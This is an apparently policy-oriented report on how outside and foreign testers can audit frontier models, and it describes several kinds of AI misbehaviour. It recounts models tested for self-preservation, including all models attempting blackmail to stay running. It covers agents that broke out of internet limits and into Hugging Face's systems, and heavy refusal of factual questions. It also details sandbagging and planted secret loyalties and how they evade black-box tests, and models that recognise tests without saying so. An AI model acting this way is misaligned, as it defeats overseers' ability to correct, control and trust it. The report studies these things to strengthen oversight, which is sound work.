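*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, included innocent models in its own game. Sandbagging is when a model conceals its real ability in a test. One team prepared five models for the main game. Two, named Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were innocent, though the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers.

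The testers had the models' weights throughout, but they were not allowed to train the models in the first phase, which took 160 person-hours. In that phase they classified only one of the five models correctly and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for use. In a second phase, which took 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

| Test | Access it needs | Result |
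|---|---|---|
| Reading answers for suspicious mistakes | Black-box | Caught a crude sandbagger in a practice game, but missed Cedar and cast suspicion on innocent models |
| Changing the instructions to draw out better answers | Black-box | Raised some innocent models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' |
| Probes that look for signs of deception in the internal activity | White-box | Pointed to Cedar, but failed on Oak and raised false alarms |
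| Training the model on one correct answer from the same test | Permission to train the model | Restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, but also improved some innocent models |
| Training the model on an answer from a different test | Permission to train the model | Worked on Cedar, which underperformed widely, but not on Oak, which did so only in hacking exercises |

The testers ran out of time before they could train Oak on a hacking exercise. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

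The black-box tests did not catch Cedar because its makers had trained it to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, which made its mistakes look natural. A hostile training team could do the same. Taylor and colleagues think their game represents a malicious developer better than it represents a model that starts to underperform by accident.

The testers held the weights, so their first failure had little to do with limited access. Their probes had correctly singled out Cedar, but they didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result. White-box access is therefore much more useful to testers who have practised with the tools on models whose faults they know.

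The result on training is more encouraging for a joint lab. Testers from state B could train a copy of the model on one good answer and measure what it could then do, without having to prove that A's engineers had hidden an ability. They could do this from another country if the lab's interface allowed it. But they would need to guess which tasks to train on, and someone would have to be able to write a good answer. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without being made to. They had only one team of testers and ten models, including those in the practice game, so they could not estimate how often such methods would succeed.

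### Loyalty to a politician or a state

A joint lab has particular reason to fear a model that secretly favours one member. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour one politician in certain circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. The models favoured the politician in about 70 per cent of conversations designed to trigger the behaviour, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the trigger.

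Lamerton and Roger then tried a range of black-box methods, varying how much the auditor knew about the plot. A fixed set of prompts never exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that the model might be loyal to someone, even if the auditor also knew what circumstances triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts. When they diluted the planted examples with ordinary conversations, no method in that set succeeded in more than about 3 per cent of attempts, even when the auditor knew the name.

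Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger cite work suggesting that a skilled saboteur could write examples that look harmless. But an investigator needs to find only one planted conversation to know where to look.

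B's testers would start with a better guess than most auditors because they would suspect A of favouring itself or harming B, but they would still have to guess the trigger. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every possible beneficiary with every possible trigger, but they think this would be impractical for even a moderately long list. Thirty beneficiaries and fifty triggers make 1,500 pairs, which would take 30,000 conversations at twenty per pair.

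Sheshadri and colleagues found that seeing a model's internals can help testers less than a good tool that doesn't use them. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An AI agent did the searching, so they could repeat each search 16 times with each set of tools. Using ordinary chat, the agent included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5 per cent of searches. The best tool, which gave no view of the internals, raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI to write many different openings, which the model continued as plain text. None of the white-box tools, which use the internals, did as well. One meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the model reported faults it didn't have.

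The agent may have been part of the problem, since it was one of Anthropic's smaller models and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. In the hardest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from examples and then had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent never saw the training data, which was the most useful evidence in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. The best black-box tools bypassed the normal chat format, which a lab might not let outsiders do.

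### Trading access for data and computing power

Auditing games usually compare a few packages of access. Goyal and colleagues instead varied access separately from the number of questions an auditor can ask and the auditor's computing power.

The experiments varied the auditor's access in levels, each adding to the one below. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind that answer. A neural network works in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before it. Higher levels of access added the internal activity of the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input.

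Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. The probe's number of parameters, or adjustable values, represented computing power. The researchers trained and tested probes at many combinations of access *ℓ*, data *n* and computing power *p*, running each combination 64 times. They could then draw curves through all the combinations with the same best audit score, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). An auditor can trade access for data where a curve connects low access and plentiful data with high access and scarce data, but not where more data never raises the score to the level that access gives.

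| | Unequal treatment | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model score one group higher than another on average, and by how much? | Did the developer pass off the answer to another input as the real one? | Did the model lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
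| Data | 4 to 100 questions per estimate | 1 to 1,400 questions per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

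For unequal treatment, the auditor estimates

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

More questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was moderately large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is in the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. If B wanted to know whether a model scored its citizens' loan applications lower than those of A's citizens, testing the model on many well-chosen applications would probably help B more than seeing the weights.

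The result was the opposite when the simulated developer swapped answers. It received a question and returned the model's answer to a different one, chosen so that the false answer looked plausible. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many questions it asked or how large its probe was. Seeing the score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08, averaged over all amounts of data and computing power. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. Together, these gains brought the average to about 0.7, which is useful but far from certain. Once the auditor could see inside the model, asking more questions also helped, up to about 100 for each model.

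Something similar could happen if A ran B's test questions on its own machines and sent back the results. The experiment may overstate B's chances of catching a cheat, because the developer handed over the real internal activity from the swapped question, and a more determined cheat could fabricate that too. Goyal and colleagues think many layers of activity are harder to fake than a single answer, but that an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fakery. B's testers would be safer if they recorded the internal activity themselves.

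When the task was to detect lies, more data partly made up for less access. Each model had either told the truth about a set of simple statements or followed an instruction to deceive. Seeing the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 when the auditor could not see any hidden layer, and about 0.06 when it could. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

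How well extra data could make up for limited access also depended on the model. Using only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where extra data could make up for the missing layers. A treaty that based testers' access on a study of one model might therefore give them too little access to the next.

With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the original lies to 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had announced a harmful purpose. For one kind, detection was no better than guessing on two of the models. More data usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie too closely. Testers in a joint lab would have the same trouble if they could practise only on lies they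 had asked for, since a planted objective might produce quite different ones.

The first two tasks used tiny models with only five input values each, and none of the tasks gave the auditor the training data or let it choose each question based on earlier answers. The exact numbers will not apply to a frontier model. The difference between the tasks is more likely to hold, because it depends on where the evidence is. If a swap does not change the model's final answers, an auditor cannot detect it from those answers alone, however many it sees.

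A lab that limits what outside testers can see can also limit how fast they query the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that such rate limits can leave testers with too few results to be statistically reliable. If A refused to show B's testers the model's internals and also capped their queries, the testers could not make up for the missing access by running more queries.

### The argument in 2024

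The dispute over access began before most of these experiments. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* when most publicly known outside tests of private companies' models were black-box. They argued that a model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so such tests can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without removing the underlying fault.

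They thought that seeing a model's internals could give stronger evidence of safety. For example, a tester might worry that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. The tester could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals for years without covering every subject. But if nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished the two groups, it could hardly be adjusting its answers to please them.

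Later work supports Casper and colleagues most clearly on what they called "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and code. It also supports them on careful sandbagging and swapped answers. It gives less support to the idea that white-box tools are generally better. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best results without such tools, and Goyal and colleagues found that most of the benefit could come from a single layer.

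Casper and colleagues proposed keeping the weights safe by having testers work either through an interface to the developer's servers or at the developer's site. Charnock and colleagues later proposed the same two arrangements. The interface would let distant testers run almost any analysis, perhaps after developing their methods on a mock version of the model. Designing it was still an unsolved problem, partly because some internal readings would let a tester reconstruct the weights. As a precedent for on-site work, Casper and colleagues cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sent more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities.

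*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, was more positive about black-box access, calling it the necessary minimum. Cen later worked on the 2026 study of data and computing power. She and Alur said one advantage of black-box tests is that their results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the model doesn't behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

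### When a model can tell it is in a test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but mentioned them less. When the Institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. It raised the possibility that it was being tested unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11 per cent. A tester who relied on reading what the models wrote unprompted would have concluded that the newer one noticed tests less often.

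Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a simple probe to examine the internal activity of six open models. At the best layer of each model, the probe could tell test questions from ordinary conversations, though with only moderate accuracy (AUROC above 0.7). Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would give one. Test questions and everyday chats also differ in other ways, so the probe may partly have detected differences in style.

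These doubts have already affected tests of commercial models. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment (roughly, whether it has the goals its developers intended). The model had said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its results unreliable. METR (2026), a US organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

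Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favoured their own survival. The researchers then changed the internal activity of some models to suppress signs that the models had recognised a test. This did not raise the self-preservation score of either model for which they reported the result, which suggests that those two models had not been hiding anything. Strengthening these signs in one model lowered its score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, so recognition could still affect the result.

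Claude Haiku 4.5 had a low self-preservation score, 12.7 per cent, and showed signs of recognising the test in 42.6 per cent of cases, the highest rate in the sample. Without access to the model's internals, the researchers could not tell whether it behaved well in general or only because it had noticed the test. B's testers would often be in this position if they had only black-box access to a joint model. They could make their tests harder to recognise by basing them on real requests from B's own ministries, but they could not directly check whether this had worked.

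### What a foreign team could find from a distance

None of these experiments compared testers from different countries. They varied how much testers could see, so their results would apply equally to a team from A with the same restrictions.

With only black-box access, a team in B's capital could plausibly find faults that appear in ordinary answers. If the team is allowed enough questions, these could include worse treatment of B's citizens. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, ordinary chat was enough to reliably identify habits such as flattery and self-promotion. B's team could also confirm a dangerous ability if the model displays it, and might catch a clumsy attempt to hide one.

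It would probably not notice if A's engineers had hidden an ability by making the model imitate a weaker model, or if A had swapped the model's answers before sending them back. It would probably also miss a loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances, unless it guessed both whom the loyalty served and what triggered it. If the model could recognise a test of its behaviour without mentioning it, a good result would be weak evidence.

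B's team could improve these odds without taking the weights home. If allowed to train a copy of the model, the team could more easily uncover hidden abilities, and readings from the hidden layers would help it notice swapped answers. The best evidence so far favours searching the training data to find a planted loyalty.

The team could in principle do all of this through a remote connection, but it would have to know that the material was genuine. Lamerton and Roger's monitor read conversations from the same mixtures that had trained their models, but A could train on one copy of the data and give B a different, clean copy, in which the search would find nothing. To rule this out, B would need a record made as training began, such as a digital fingerprint of every data file, and somebody it trusted in A's data centre to check that those were the files in use.

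## AI models tested by rival companies and by several governments

Researchers who run an auditing game know what they have hidden in the model, so they can count what the testers miss. Nobody can do this for a publicly released model, because there is no list of what testers should find. Organisations with different interests have tested released models under two arrangements. In the summer of 2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Between November 2024 and July 2025, a network of government institutes ran three joint exercises.

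### The access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Of these, o3 and o4-mini reasoned in writing before they answered, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did not. Anthropic tested the same four models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out another OpenAI model, o3-pro, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's testing tools best supported.

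Both companies worked through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. They relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because these would have interfered with the tests. Each company left in place the refusals it had trained into its models, and some of OpenAI's tests measured how easily a user could get round them.

This was black-box access, though fairly generous, since OpenAI could also read Claude's written reasoning. Neither company could examine the other's weights or search its training data for a planted objective. Both tested only models that had already been released, so a bad result could not delay a release.

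The testers also lacked some tools they used on their own models. Some of Anthropic's tests rely on prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. OpenAI's API did not offer this to outsiders, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Under access parity, Anthropic's staff could have used prefilling whenever OpenAI's own testers could.

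### What the two companies found

In OpenAI's tests, both Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were more easily fooled when a user put a harmful request in the past tense, for example by asking how people used to promote racism. On factual questions without internet access, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. They therefore made few false statements, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers on questions about real people.

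OpenAI also tested the models in 13 scenarios that tempted them to deceive, running each scenario 100 times. In one, the model faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least. Claude Opus 4 did worse with written reasoning on than off. Its reasoning was also hard to interpret because it often avoided words associated with lying, even when the model went on to deceive. By contrast, o3 usually stated its plan openly, so a tester relying on the models' reasoning would have caught it more easily.

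Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model showed some tendency to flatter users, and some models went along with users' delusions. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if a scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong motive.

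Each company used in-house tests, so it could report results that the other could not have produced. It is less clear how much either learned about its own models. OpenAI wrote that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic had found. It placed more value on test scenarios outside its usual range, such as those in which a model might report its employer's crimes.

Each company reported findings that favoured its competitor. Anthropic judged o3 to be better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to harmful requests, an automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading mistakes explained most of the gap. For example, one request asked what a landlord who disliked disabled people could tell prospective tenants.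 Claude Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen applicants, and the grader marked this as a failure because it was not a blunt refusal.

The tests may still have been unintentionally unfair. OpenAI had developed almost all its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios could easily miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Most of Anthropic's tests used software that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models look worse than they were. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to score the results. Testers from state B would have similar trouble with a model trained by state A if they had tuned their tests on B's own models.

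The exchange depended on goodwill, since either company could have ended it at any time. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to its API, saying that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests in TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

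### Three exercises by government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

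| Exercise | Leaders | What the institutes tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | The three institutes got different scores from the same model, which did far better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan for languages, the UK for cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages; a separate part covered cybersecurity | In Swahili, results differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models, which sometimes gave partial harmful instructions along with a disclaimer |
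| July 2025 | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, the UK for cybersecurity | AI agents, meaning models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks | Automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scorer |

Three members led the first exercise, with unspecified "input" from the others. All ten members took some part in the second, though the US contributed only to the discussion of the cybersecurity results. The US did not join the third. Adan and colleagues had found no later published exercise by October 2026.

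The exercises were mainly practice. For the first, the institutes knowingly picked two tests that leading models had almost mastered, because they wanted to learn how to work together, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains. The second examined a more useful question, whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The named models in both exercises were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download them, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission and no member had to trust another to supply the genuine model.

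### How the same model got different scores

In the first exercise, the US, UK and Singapore institutes gave Llama-3.1 the same set of school mathematics problems. All three first showed the model eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore used identical ones. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the US's.

The three teams exchanged their code and output logs and reviewed the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answers and to the way each team's program picked the final answer out of the text. The length limit matters because a model that reasons step by step may reach it before giving its result. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

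The reading test also produced different scores, this time because the teams had deliberately written different instructions to see how much the wording mattered.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with no examples but with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

An F1 score combines precision (how much of what the model gave was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave):

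F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The UK and US reported margins of error under half a point for these scores, yet their results were 9.4 points apart. Margins of error like these don't account for the choices a team makes before testing.

Suppose the members of a joint lab agreed to hold back any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill. A model with these results would fail if the US institute tested it and pass if the UK's did, and both could defend their methods. The higher score is usually the better guide to dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will also spend time refining the instructions. For everyday reliability, a lower score from simple instructions may be closer to what a ministry clerk would experience. The institutes discussed registering their methods before testing, and the US, UK and Singapore reported the range of scores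 instead of choosing one. A lab that neither registered its methods nor reported a range could end up arguing about the method only after it knew whose model had failed.

The mathematics problem was easier to settle because all three institutes were willing to share their logs. If A ran the tests and sent B only the final percentages, B's staff could see that a score looked low but not that A's program had cut the answers short.

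Test results also depend on which tools and features the evaluator uses. OpenAI's models accept a message from the developer of an app, and Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left this message out when it compared the two companies' models. In one test, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away the answers. With the developer's message, o3's score rose above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Leaving the message out treated the models alike but understated how well OpenAI's would do in a real product.

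A model may look safe in a language because it understands that language poorly. OpenAI translated harmful requests into languages such as Guaraní, which is spoken mainly in Paraguay, and found that Claude sometimes resisted them only because it hadn't understood them. If C's testers saw harmless answers in their own language, they could wrongly credit the safety training, and a later model that understood the language better might give harmful answers.

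Scoring caused more trouble in the government exercises. The institutes had thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so they used other AI models to score them and had human reviewers check the results. In the second exercise, the automatic scorer disagreed with the reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. The rates were highest for Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu, an Indian language (15 per cent). In the third exercise, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili in most kinds of risk.

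With error rates like these, A could reasonably dispute a finding that its model helps with fraud in B's language 10 per cent of the time. Reviewers from both states who read the language could settle much of the argument by scoring a sample of transcripts without seeing each other's marks. They might still disagree about what counts as help, so the lab would have to define it beforehand.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

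Institutes that take part in the same exercise may have very different amounts of control over it. Adan and colleagues used the published records of all three exercises to code what each of the ten members did, and they distinguish two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how, including what counts as harm, which tasks and measures to use, and how to score the answers and analyse the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs, and over the terms on which others may use them.

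They also divide design authority into two levels. An institute with framework authority sets the test's rules, while one with only content authority supplies tasks, data or translations that fit those rules.

| Institute | Documented role in February 2025 | Documented role in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Worked on translation and analysis |
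| Australia | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | Worked on translation and analysis | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Joined the discussions | Ran models |
| Kenya | Marked and analysed answers | Designed new parts |
| Canada | Worked on translation and analysis | Worked on translation and analysis |
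| US | Joined the discussions | None |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya's role in design grew, but the records do not show it running a model. In the second exercise, its staff marked Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis. In the third, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools needed for them. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own testing platform, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. Australia, France and South Korea also helped design that exercise without leading it, and all three ran their own tests.

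The EU AI Office had the opposite role in the third exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had designed any of them, which they call "execution without design".

National wealth doesn't fully explain who ran the models. Canada is rich, but its role was similar to Kenya's. It translated, marked and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and no record shows it running a model. Canada and Kenya may both have agreed to specialise in this work. Official reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't prove that an institute ran no models. The records also conflict about who led the July 2025 exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*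 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Japan as a third leader, while Adan and colleagues list it as a contributor that did translation, marking and analysis.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI. Those in which Africans designed the evaluation but depended on outsiders for computing power or model access were at most partly independent. For example, one group of African researchers created a test in six African languages and ran it on commercial models with free credits from OpenAI, which also employed several co-authors. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The cases still show how a provider could stop an evaluation without changing its design. Two projects achieved high independence with modest resources,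 one of them using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers, but testing a frontier model in depth would cost far more.

The division of work may also affect which errors evaluators notice. In the third exercise, automatic scoring was often least reliable in Swahili, Hindi and Telugu. Kenya's staff could read the Swahili answers but did not control the scorer, so they had little power to correct its errors. India had no institute in the network. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division caused the scoring errors.

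Nothing in the records gave Kenya a right to rerun its fraud tasks if it doubted the results. It could have downloaded the open models from the second exercise and rented computers to run them. State C could not do this in a joint lab that kept its model's weights secret. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead the testing of at least one kind of harm, including the scoring, and get direct access to the model and computing power. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using the tests they helped build. Kenya's role in the third exercise met none of these conditions in full.

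### How far the cooperation went

OpenAI and Anthropic published results that favoured a competitor, which is some evidence that rivals can test each other honestly. They also had the skill to do it, since both build frontier models, much as Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads. But Livermore's reviewers have a legal right to the data behind a Los Alamos warhead, while each AI company saw little more of the other's model than a paying customer would. By Adan and colleagues' definitions, each company had design authority over the tests it ran, and the company being tested had infrastructure authority. Outside evaluators did not begin working inside the two companies until 2026.

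The government institutes were more open with one another, at least in the first exercise, when the lead institutes shared code and logs to find out why their scores differed. This made the institutes better at testing. But no model's release depended on the findings, so the exercises did not show whether a government would accept a result that delayed a model it wanted. The few institutes that led the exercises kept most of the control over the tests.

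Neither arrangement involved governments that regard each other as adversaries. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, and neither China nor Russia belongs to the network. The US, UK and Singapore resolved their mathematics discrepancy within about two months of starting because their experts met every week and let each other inspect their work. Hostile governments might refuse to do the same when testing a model's hacking skills, because the test questions and logs could reveal what their own security agencies know how to do.

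## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used each other's APIs and learned little about how the models were trained. In 2026 both companies began letting outside researchers work in their offices as embedded evaluators, with access to internal records, staff and, in some cases, unreleased models. This is the closest existing example of testers who are independent of the developer but have extensive access to its internal information. The companies decide how much access to give and can remove information from the evaluators' reports.

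Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reasons for working inside a company. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, notes that until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for a long time, and a model with bad intentions could already have tampered with its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester can't learn by questioning a model.

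### From the first pilot to the November agreements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026).

The second followed an internal test in which OpenAI's agents got round the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

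In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging the same kind of access. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publicly disclose them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

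Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work under the new arrangement (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can make them leave out sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out anyone who holds equity in the company they evaluate or depends on it financially or operationally.

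OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations on 16 November. By then METR had published the most detailed findings so far from inside a frontier developer.

### METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. If each model helps build its successor, a company's most capable systems could improve faster than outsiders can assess them.

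METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly for data analysis. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

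METR got more access than it expected, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models and made researchers available to explain the scores. METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place a model the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. METR was studying the pace of research, and records may be more useful for that than conversations with a model, but a team that had to certify a model for B's hospitals would need to test it.

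METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = rise per month since October 2025 / rise per month before.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
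|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

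Most of the team agreed on a figure of about two. AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. This is a fair summary of the central estimate, but it leaves out the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. In informal polls they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run. Testers benefit from access to the builders, but they also need data to check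 the builders' impressions.

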